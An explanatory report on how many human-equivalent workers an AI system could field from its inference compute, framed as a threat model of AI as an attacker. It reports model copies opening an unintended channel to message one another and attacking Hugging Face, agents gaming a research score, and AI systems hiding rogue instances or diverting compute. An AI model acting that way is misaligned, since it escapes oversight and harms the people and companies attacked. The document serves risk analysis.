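# Parallel copies and inference compute as an AI attacker's workforce

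## Counting the workers an AI system can field

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies of the model at once, each working on its own task, whereas a human gang or intelligence service can only do as much at once as its members can. Researchers who study the dangers of AI therefore want to know how many workers a model amounts to when it runs at scale, and whether they could carry out attacks that a small group of people could not.

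The size of an AI system's workforce depends on whether one counts every running copy, only the copies in contact with one another, or only those taking part in an attack. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched tens of thousands of copies of its models in a test of hacking skill. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the copies found a way to exchange messages that OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

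This section covers four kinds of evidence on how many workers an AI system can field, in this order: calculations that convert computing power into workers, experiments that run many copies at once, observations of real deployments and incidents, and threat models that depend on a large workforce.

### People, time and money

A threat model sets out who could cause a harm, with what resources and by what steps. The threat actor is the party that carries out the harm, which here means the AI system unless the text names someone else. Most existing threat models describe human actors and specify how many people are involved. The American research organisation RAND uses a five-level scale of "operational capacity" (OC) in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how AI companies can protect their research secrets.

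| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | 1, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, lone professional | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, criminal syndicate | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million |
| OC4, leading state group | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million |
| OC5, top state's priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | years | $1 billion |

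The scale covers more than headcount. In its earlier study of the theft of model weights, RAND lists funding, expertise, workforce size, existing access and infrastructure as the ways attackers differ, and acknowledges reducing them to one dimension. The top two levels also assume the backing of a state, with legal cover and the power to intercept communications, which a thousand extra workers would not provide. However, RAND words each level as a comparison (an operation "comparable to" ten professionals, or a hundred), so the definitions don't require the workers to be human.

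Adding people to a human group is expensive. Skilled recruits are scarce and take time to train. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion for training. Recruits also have to be paid. The OC4 budget works out at $100,000 per person for the year, which also has to cover the operation's other expenses. Larger groups also need more layers of management. *Inside the Halls of a Cybercrime Business*, a study by the security company Trend Micro, classes criminal groups of one to five people as small, with one layer of management; groups of up to 49 as medium, with two layers; and groups of 50 or more as large, with three. Most are small, with revenues of no more than $500,000 a year.

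Each new recruit also makes secrecy harder, since police can arrest recruits and rivals can bribe them. Trend Micro assembled its cases from arrests and insider information, which suggests that these groups did not keep their secrets especially well. States can build much larger forces than gangs can. RAND cites a remark by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. But a state builds such a force over many years and can't double it in a month.

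### One set of weights, many instances

Running another copy of a model requires no recruiting or additional training. Each copy, usually called an instance, is one running session of the model with its own task and its own context, which is the text available to it. All instances share the same weights, so the developer pays for training once and every instance has the model's full abilities from the moment it starts.

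Each instance needs computing power to run. Models read and write text in tokens, which are a little shorter than a word on average; *Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses a ratio of 0.75 words per token. Every token takes a certain number of arithmetic operations on a chip, including the tokens of working-out that many models write before they answer. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model, as opposed to training it. A set of chips can serve many instances at once, but only up to some total number of tokens per second, called its throughput. Throughput rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips because most of the computation can be done in parallel, as *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, points out. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but a copy can't work without chips to run on, so inference compute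 limits the size of the workforce.

Companies use several kinds of chip, so forecasters usually measure computing power in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of low-precision (8-bit) operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents. The unit is only a rough guide to how many tokens the chips produce, because it doesn't account for how fast they can move data in and out of memory. Epoch AI notes in its estimate of OpenAI's "digital workers" that this speed is typically the limit when an instance writes with a long context.

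In the same autumn 2025 estimate, Epoch AI put around 44 percent of OpenAI's computing power toward inference and the rest toward training and experiments. A company that wanted more workers could move chips to inference, but this would slow its research.

Chip fleets grow much faster than any body of trained people. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock tripled in 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Better software also gets more work out of the same chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that once AI systems do all AI research, the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the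 automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

### The workers identity

Forecasters turn computing power into people with a single division:

workers = total tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one person's day of work

The result is a number of human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI running time that does what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. If the model cannot do a task at all, the denominator is undefined, and adding chips does not change that.

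If 100 chips each produce 10 million tokens a day, together they produce 1 billion. (Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply about 40 million tokens a day per H100 equivalent.) If the model needs 1 million tokens to do a person's day of work, the chips do the work of 1,000 people, which is the headcount of RAND's highest level.

The denominator, the number of tokens a person produces in a day, is much less certain than the numerator, and people have measured it in very different ways. The average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, so if we count speech, the 100 chips would equal nearly 50,000 people. Epoch AI thinks that counting spoken or written words undercounts human work, because people think far more than they say, so it uses a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. That comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours, which makes the 100 chips equal to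 roughly 4,200 workers.

Epoch AI's other approach starts from finished tasks. On software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour. A day of such work therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and by this count the same chips equal between 125 and 1,250 workers. This approach seems the better guide for a threat model because it counts completed work, but it holds only for tasks like the ones timed. Epoch AI observes that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking time would suggest, so an hour of translation should be counted as far fewer tokens than an hour of debugging.

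The number of workers also depends on which tokens are counted. An instance working through a long task re-reads its whole context at every step, which takes little compute because the chips store earlier results. These re-readings, called cache reads, can far outnumber all other tokens. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that reworks published finance papers. A typical run produced 1.29 million output tokens but used 126 million tokens in total, including cache reads. At that ratio, counting all tokens in the numerator but only output tokens in the denominator would overstate the number of workers nearly a hundredfold. The mistake is easy to make because, as *Photons = Tokens* notes, AI companies disclose their token volumes selectively and do not share a definition.

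Published estimates therefore vary, though recent ones are high. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, expect that a single leading developer's current computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs.

### Four quantities inside one word

"Workforce" covers four things that can vary separately, and the identity combines some of them and omits others.

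The number of instances is the easiest measure to observe and probably the least informative. In the finance study, the typical paper used about 88 agents, of which about 20 had assigned roles, such as finding the paper's data or writing code, and about 66 were "executors". The run lasted 22 hours from the first agent to the last, including waits, but the agents with assigned roles worked for a combined total of only about seven hours, so counting the 88 agents as 88 colleagues working side by side would be badly wrong.

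Serial speed is the rate at which a single instance produces tokens. Forecasters often state it as a multiple of human thinking speed, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 tokens a second. The billion tokens a day in the example could come from about 230 instances running at 50 tokens a second, or from about 1,400 running at human speed. The identity gives 1,000 workers either way, but the two workforces suit different tasks. A few fast instances finish sooner when each step depends on the result of the one before, while many slow ones are well suited to scanning ten thousand separate computers for weaknesses. The 230 fast instances can equal 1,000 people on eight-hour days partly because they also work through the night.

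Quality and reliability enter the identity only through the number of tokens used per finished task. If a model succeeds at a task half the time and can tell when it has failed, it needs two attempts on average for each success, so the tokens per task double and the workforce halves. If it can't tell, extra instances produce more wrong answers along with more right ones, and someone has to sort them. Chan and colleagues expect rapid progress, but they write that present systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and cannot complete some tasks at all.

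Repeated attempts help least when they fail for the same reasons. Instances share their weights, so they tend to share blind spots, and whatever stops one may stop all of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes this correlated failure as a danger to institutions that come to depend on the same models, but it would also be a weakness for an attacker. A thousand human burglars would each bring different experience to a lock, while a thousand instances would bring the same experience, varied only by chance and different instructions.

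The identity leaves out how far the instances work together. Dividing tokens by tokens treats the work as a set of separate jobs, but few serious attacks consist of separate jobs. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that copies of one model with different role names may search more widely but "do not automatically provide independent evidence". It also cites an experiment on multi-step reasoning in which a single agent matched or outperformed several multi-agent arrangements with the same token budget, though it limits that result to the models and tasks tested. Human teams also lose effort to duplication, which Chan and colleagues list among the reasons why adding researchers, human or artificial, brings diminishing returns.

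*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on his blog, Cold Takes, argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. In his example, the chips used to train a model could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the systems would coordinate with one another, and leaves the reasons for later essays. A reader who doubts that assumption can accept all of his numbers and still reject his conclusion.

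### Owned capacity and directed capacity

Everything so far concerns what a set of chips could do if somebody devoted it to one purpose. An AI system acting on its own does not start with chips devoted to its purpose. Applying the identity to a whole company gives the workforce the company could field, and the AI would have only the part it could divert to its own use.

The chips a company owns, uses and controls are not always the same, which complicates any estimate of its computing power. Five cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, mostly rent what they use. Much of Google's computing power goes to outside customers and other internal uses, so it is unavailable to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users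 Documentation* notes that when customers use a model through a cloud company's own service, the developer may have no operational control over the chips involved. The developer may therefore be unable to move those chips to other work.

An AI system acting without permission could draw on instances that people have already started for other purposes, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face, which used OpenAI computing power that the company had set aside for a test. It could start additional instances inside its developer's systems and try to hide them. Or it could run on outside machines, which it would have to rent or break into. It would then also need a copy of its own weights or access to some other model.

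METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, written with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR concluded that AI agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

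The gap between owned and directed capacity can outweigh every other uncertainty in the calculation. In the example above, 100 chips did the work of 1,000 people. A system that could quietly use one of those chips would have ten workers, the headcount of a criminal syndicate on RAND's scale. To field a hundred workers, it would need ten chips and would have to keep them running without anyone asking what they were for.

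## Estimates that divide computing power by the needs of one worker

Forecasters have estimated the number of AI workers in four main ways. Some start from the computing power used to train a model, some compare chips with the human brain, some count tokens, and some work back from the hourly price of running an agent. Their estimates range from about 100,000 workers to about 300 million, partly because they are for different years and partly because forecasters disagree about how much computing power one worker needs.

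### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Training a leading model occupies a vast number of chips, and when the training ends the developer can use the same chips to run copies. Holden Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies, in his Cold Takes essay, comes from this idea. He took his inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on "biological anchors", which estimates how much computing a human-level system would need by comparing it with quantities from biology, such as the computing power of the brain. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Karnofsky imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do from a remote computer. His footnotes contain the calculation:

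1. Training the system takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The training budget would therefore pay for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each.

Karnofsky assumed that training would take little enough compute for the system to arrive by 2036, and that running it would take about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. He notes that her central assumptions would give even more copies. Both estimates are the ratio of training compute to running compute, which nobody could measure because nobody had a human-level system.

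For existing models the ratio is much smaller. A model uses roughly as many operations to read a token in training as to write one afterwards (training takes a few times more), so the computing that trained a model can produce roughly as many tokens as the model read. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord roughly estimates that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reads about 10 trillion tokens in training. At a human thinking speed of 500 tokens a minute, that is about 38,000 years of thinking. To get to 300 million years, Karnofsky's system would need training equivalent to reading thousands of times as many tokens, but Ord puts the unused text on the indexed web at only about 30 times what a GPT-4-level model reads. Most of the training would probably have to consist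 of something else, such as practice on problems that other models generate.

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tried to base the ratio between the compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it on a real model. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train and takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ to produce a token, so its training compute could produce about 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of thinking. Steinhardt expected the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 10²⁸ operations, 33,000 times as many. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training data together, so the operations needed per token grow only with the square root of the operations used in training. The ratio therefore also grows with the square root, by a factor of about 180, which raises 3,400 years to 620,000. GPT-3 was also about four times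 larger than ideal for its training compute, and correcting for that gives 2.5 million years.

After allowing for developers running short of text, Steinhardt settled on 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. If the training run lasted a little over a year, its owner would have enough chips to run about 1.5 million copies at that speed. He thought Karnofsky's number was too high, and scaling his own forecast up to Karnofsky's training budget of 10³⁰ operations gave him 18 million.

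The number of training chips has since become a poor guide to how many copies of a model a company can run, because companies now keep large fleets of chips for inference. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between inference and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of the research share in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Counting only the chips used for the final training run would therefore leave out most of the hardware that could run the finished model.

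### Comparing chips with brains

Another approach divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI describes it to contrast it with its own token count. OpenAI's inference chips could perform about 10²⁵ operations a day in autumn 2025. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. The chips would then equal about 116,000 workers, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000.

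Epoch AI's token-based estimate of 7 million workers is about 70 times larger than the brain-based estimate of 100,000, not about 500 times larger as Epoch AI states. The brain-based estimate also assumes that each worker works 24 hours a day, while the token-based estimate assumes eight. With eight-hour days, the brain-based estimate rises to about 350,000 and the gap shrinks to about 20 times.

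A 20-fold gap is still large, and the computation needed to generate tokens explains much of it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. On METR's software tasks, it needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what takes a person a day. That comes to between 8 × 10¹⁶ and 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, while a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 2.9 × 10¹⁹ in eight hours. GPT-5 thus does a day of this work with 6 to 360 times fewer operations than the brain. The brain figure probably overstates the computation needed for work that AI systems already do well. It might be a better guide for work they can't do yet, but there is no way to check, and Epoch AI points out that the brain's rate is hard to estimate.

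### Counting tokens

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a token-based forecast in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (2024). He expected fleets of tens of millions of AI chips by 2027, and assumed that the cost of producing a token with the best model would stay about the same and that people think at about 100 tokens a minute. On these assumptions, companies could run perhaps 100 million "human-researcher-equivalents". Steinhardt's rate of 500 tokens a minute would cut that to 20 million. Aschenbrenner calls his rate a rough order-of-magnitude guess, and he gave the workforce estimate only to show that a very large workforce was plausible.

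Epoch AI made the most detailed calculation, for OpenAI in autumn 2025. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 800,000 to 1.4 million, and used about 480,000 of them for inference. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, so Epoch AI assumed that these ran at 5 to 30 percent of it, which gives 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

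Epoch AI checked this estimate against usage of OpenAI's products. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens in total. Adding a quarter for software developers who pay to use the models directly gives 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. This suggests the estimate has the right order of magnitude, although Google's count may include text that the models only read.

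Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 that a person thinks in eight hours gives about 80 million workers. Dividing by the 800,000 to 8 million tokens that GPT-5 needs for a day's work on METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. Epoch AI blended the two estimates to avoid relying wholly on either, and arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

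A median of 7 million implies that a day of human work takes about 2.7 million tokens, eleven times the thinking-speed figure. Research on thinking speed could support a number that high. Steinhardt and Epoch AI both use a rate of 380 words a minute, which is the speed of "elliptic" thought, in which people think in flashes of words rather than sentences. Steinhardt reports that writing these thoughts out as full sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute, which over eight hours is also 2.7 million tokens. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the 80 million figure depends on counting a person's thoughts in condensed form and the model's in full.

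Token use also varies a lot between models and even between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports on eight leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Runs on the same task differed by up to 30 times in total tokens, and the runs that used more tokens were not more accurate. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. Human experts' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to token use. A workforce estimate based on GPT-5's token use could therefore be badly wrong for another company's model, and it can't be adjusted for a new kind of task by asking people how hard the task is.

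One can avoid the problem by ignoring tokens and estimating how long a person would have taken to do what the agent did. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes using another model as a judge to make these estimates from transcripts of coding sessions. The judge is instructed not to give credit for wordiness, so for a long design document it estimates only how long a person would need to arrive at the design. METR compared the judge's estimates with 34 by its own staff, most of whom were judging their own sessions. The judge's estimates were within two to three times the human ones on average, with occasional larger misses. That is a small error next to Epoch AI's interval. However, the method works only on past sessions, so it can't predict how much work a larger group of agents would do.

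### The token count with newer chip numbers

Epoch AI has since estimated how much computing power five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025. Its token calculation implies about 15 workers per H100 equivalent (7 million ÷ 480,000), and this ratio can be used to convert the newer chip counts into workers. The table assumes that each developer uses half of its chips for inference, but Epoch AI has evidence for this only for OpenAI.

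| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Workers if half run inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 12.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 11.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 8.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 7.3 million |
| SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4.5 million |

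The estimate for OpenAI nearly doubles within a few months, from 7 million to about 13 million. Uncertainty about its chips gives a range of 9 million to 16 million, while the range of token use on METR's tasks gives 4 million to 43 million. Better measurements of how many tokens a day's work takes would therefore narrow the estimate much more than better chip counts.

Together, the five developers could run about 45 million workers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative worldwide sales of AI chips at about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. New chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. If all of them ran a model like GPT-5, they would do the work of 175 to 230 million people. That is an upper limit, because many of them run other things, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on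 Meta's apps.

Figures for the end of 2026 are forecasts. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so Epoch AI expects computing power to grow about fourfold over the year. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100 equivalents, enough for about 51 million workers if it used half of them for inference. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents. That would add more than 4 million workers if Anthropic used all of it for inference.

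All of these updates still use GPT-5's compute per token and tokens per task. A larger model, or one that uses more tokens per task, would lower the estimates in proportion, while more efficient software would raise them.

### Working back from prices

The hourly price of running an agent avoids most of these difficulties because it already includes the tokens, chips and idle time. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. They worked a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, specifies that this sum covers API calls (payment for the use of Claude) and computing. The agents were training small models in their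 experiments, so running the agents alone would have cost less.

At $22 an hour, $1 million buys about 45,000 agent-hours. If an agent-hour is worth a human hour, that is about 23 years of full-time work for one person, at 2,000 hours a year. The buyer could also run 1,000 agents at once for just under two days. RAND's ten-person criminal syndicate has the same budget. Ten people working full time for six months put in 10,000 hours, so the agents would supply more than four times as many hours.

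Whether an agent-hour is worth a human hour depends on the task. In the Anthropic study, scores ran from 0, if the strong model ended up no better than its weak teacher, to 1, if it did as well as a model trained on the correct answers. Two researchers who spent seven days tuning earlier methods reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97. But Anthropic chose a problem with a single score that a computer could check, which suits agents unusually well, and it caught some of them finding ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The agents' best method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

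A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a larger human baseline of 28 experienced researchers, each with up to eight hours. The agents' best methods for correcting ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery, also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had practised on. So the poor transfer in the first study may not be a general weakness, although the gap in size between a small research model and a commercial one is much larger than 4.7 times.

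Epoch AI calculated a lower price. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, so an hour's worth of human work on METR's software tasks cost between $1 and $10, compared with the $50 to $100 an engineer might charge. At $1 to $10 an hour, $1 million buys 100,000 to 1 million hours of human work, or 50 to 500 working years. Epoch AI priced completed work by the time it would take a human, whereas Anthropic priced an hour of an agent's running time, whether or not the agent made progress.

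Milkweed's blog post *Compute as People* uses prices to estimate how much chip time an hour of human work takes. In METR's study, about $80 of model use did the work of about 13 human hours, or about $6 an hour. Renting an H100 from Amazon cost about twice that per hour, so an hour of expert work took about half an hour of chip time, on tasks that the models could already do. The world had about 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2024, enough to do the work of 8 million people at any given moment. Milkweed compares this with about a billion knowledge workers and concludes that computing power, rather than ability, would limit AI to about 1 percent of their work.

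Chips can run around the clock, so Milkweed's 8 million workers are equivalent to 24 million people working eight-hour days. That is six workers per H100 equivalent, compared with Epoch AI's 15. The estimates are close given how little the two calculations have in common, but the agreement may be partly luck, since Milkweed's result depends on Amazon's rental price. If a chip cost $3 an hour instead of $12, the same $6 would buy two hours of chip time, and 4 million chips would equal 2 million workers at any moment instead of 8 million.

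### Will the first human-level systems be too expensive to copy?

The estimates so far treat the computing power needed to run a worker as fixed, or as changing smoothly. Ord argues that it could jump when AI systems reach human level. Developers once improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, but then found that a model also does better if it spends longer on each answer, which uses more inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times the inference per task improves a model about as much as five times the training.

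Scaling up training and scaling up inference have opposite effects on the size of the workforce. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power for training, it has ten times as many chips on which to run the finished model, and each copy needs only about three times as much computing power, so the number of copies roughly triples. If the developer instead gives each task ten times as much inference, each copy needs ten times as much computing power and there are no extra chips, so the number of copies falls to a tenth. With a hundred times as much inference, a new model could start work on only 1 percent as many tasks. Ord adds that the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread.

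*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, by researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, makes the same two points. A January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Scaling inference*, applies them to Karnofsky's forecast. OpenAI's o3 model, in its most expensive setting, cost about $3,000 per task, so $1 million would buy about 330 tasks. The post argues that hundreds of millions of copies become much less plausible if the first human-level systems are as expensive to run.

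Ord's conclusion depends on where developers spend the extra inference. They could spend it during training instead, by having a slow version of a model work out good answers and then training a new version to give those answers directly. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. With a long search before each move, the finished program had a rating of 5,185, far above the best human players. Without search, its rating was 3,055, which is still a professional level. If the same approach worked for language models, much of the improvement would carry over to copies that use little inference. Ord thinks it might work but lists several reasons why it might not.

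Since he wrote, agents have become heavy users of inference, as he expected. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that agentic coding tasks use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. The workforce estimates above already include some of this effect. Counting the tokens GPT-5 uses on METR's tasks, rather than the tokens a person thinks, lowers the number of workers by a factor of 3 to 33.

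The premium that Ord expected has not appeared on the tasks for which there are prices. An agent that costs $22 an hour is cheaper than nearly any researcher. In the METR study that Milkweed draws on, more than 80 percent of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have charged. These prices do not refute Ord, because they are for tasks that existing models can finish, and he was writing about the first systems to match people across whole jobs.

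Any shortage of copies might also be brief. Milkweed reports that the price of output at GPT-4's level fell from about $40 per million tokens to $0.10 in under two years. If the cost of a given level of ability fell more slowly, by tenfold a year, and a company's chips kept quadrupling annually, the number of copies it could run would grow 40-fold each year. That growth would offset a hundredfold increase in inference per task in about 15 months. An AI system also doesn't need to use that much inference on every task. Ord notes that users can put 1,000 times the normal amount into one hard problem and the normal amount into the rest, so a large workforce could reserve heavy inference for the few steps that need it.

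### The estimates and their main assumptions

| Estimate | Computing power | Workers | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, Cold Takes (2022) | Training budget of 10³⁰ operations, about 2036 | 300 million copies for a year | Training costs 10¹⁶ times as much as running a copy for a second |
| Steinhardt (2023) | Training budget of 10²⁸ operations, 2030 | 1.5 million copies at human speed | Running costs grow with the square root of training costs |
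| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness (2024) | Tens of millions of chips, 2027 | 100 million | People think at 100 tokens a minute |
| Brain comparison, in Epoch AI (2025) | OpenAI's 480,000 H100 equivalents for inference | 100,000, or 350,000 on eight-hour days | A worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, like a brain |
| Token count, Epoch AI (2025) | The same 480,000 | 7 million (400,000 to 300 million) | A day's work takes about 2.7 million tokens |
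| Token count with the newer chip numbers | OpenAI, about 870,000 for inference, end of 2025 | 13 million | Newer models cost the same per task as GPT-5 |
| Token count with forecast chips | OpenAI, about 3.5 million for inference, end of 2026 | 51 million | OpenAI's computing power quadruples in 2026 |
| Prices converted to chips, Milkweed | World stock of 4 million H100 equivalents, end of 2024 | 8 million at any moment, or 24 million on eight-hour days | Half an hour of chip time does an hour of expert work |
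| Price per agent-hour, Anthropic (2026) | Whatever $1 million buys at $22 an hour | 23 for a year | An agent-hour is worth a human hour |

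## Trading the number of copies against their speed

Chips produce the most tokens when they serve hundreds of fairly slow copies at once. A much faster copy uses more chip time per token, so a fleet of chips running a thousand very fast copies does less total work than it could with slow ones. The estimates so far leave this out and treat a fleet's token output as fixed, however its owner divides it among copies.

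### Why one chip can serve hundreds of copies

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory and do about two arithmetic operations with each weight. The reading takes much longer. An H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second and does up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes at that precision. For each token, the chip therefore needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. If it runs a single copy, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

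The way around this is to read the weights once and use them for many copies before moving on, which engineers call batching. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the relation for short texts:

time per token = the longer of (size of the weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × number of weights × copies ÷ operations per second)

On an H100 the two terms are equal at about 300 copies. Up to that number, every copy of Llama 3 70B gets 47 tokens a second. Beyond it, the copies share a fixed amount of arithmetic capacity, so total output stays constant and each copy slows down. With 600 copies, each one gets about 24 tokens a second.

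This leaves out each copy's context. To write the next token, a model needs the keys and values, two lists of numbers that each layer computed earlier for every token in the context. Chips store these in memory, in the KV cache, and read all of them for each new token. Copies can share the weights but not the cache, because each has its own context.

Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache for each token of context, so a context of 100,000 tokens fills 36 gigabytes, nearly half of an H100's memory. In a batch of more than seven such copies, the chips spend longer reading caches than reading weights. Erdil calculates that at a rent of $2 an hour per H100, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million tokens, and a bigger batch does not lower this.

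Developers can shrink the cache by changing the model's design. Several parts of the model can share one set of keys and values, or the model can store a compressed version, as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 does. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 60 kilobytes per token of context, a sixth of what Mistral Large 2 needs, but does more arithmetic in exchange.

### Why extra chips stop helping

An owner can make each copy faster by spreading the model over several chips. With two chips, each reads half the weights, which halves the reading time. But the chips must also combine their partial results about four times in each layer, or about 320 times per token for Llama 3 70B. A message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond, and each exchange needs more messages as the number of chips grows, so beyond some number of chips, adding another makes the copy slower.

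In Erdil's simplified model, Llama 3 70B reaches its top speed of 234 tokens a second on 26 H100s. GPT-4, with the architecture that industry analysts attributed to it in 2023, reaches its top speed of only 56 tokens a second on 173 chips. No amount of extra spending on the same hardware would raise these speeds. Without communication delays between chips, each doubling of the cost per token could quadruple the speed indefinitely.

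A model's time per token grows roughly with the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, which fits this rule closely. Speculative decoding gets around part of this limit. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it could have written itself. This can halve the time per token if the large model accepts 80 percent of the drafts.

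### What speed costs

Erdil also built a fuller model that includes the time data takes to travel between chips, and used it to find a balanced setting and a top speed for several AI models. The last column below is calculated from his chip counts, assuming a single copy uses all the chips.

| Model | Balanced speed, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens | Top speed, tokens a second | Cost per million tokens at top speed |
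|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 189 | $70 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 122 | $220 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 215 | $36 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 106 | $2,400 |

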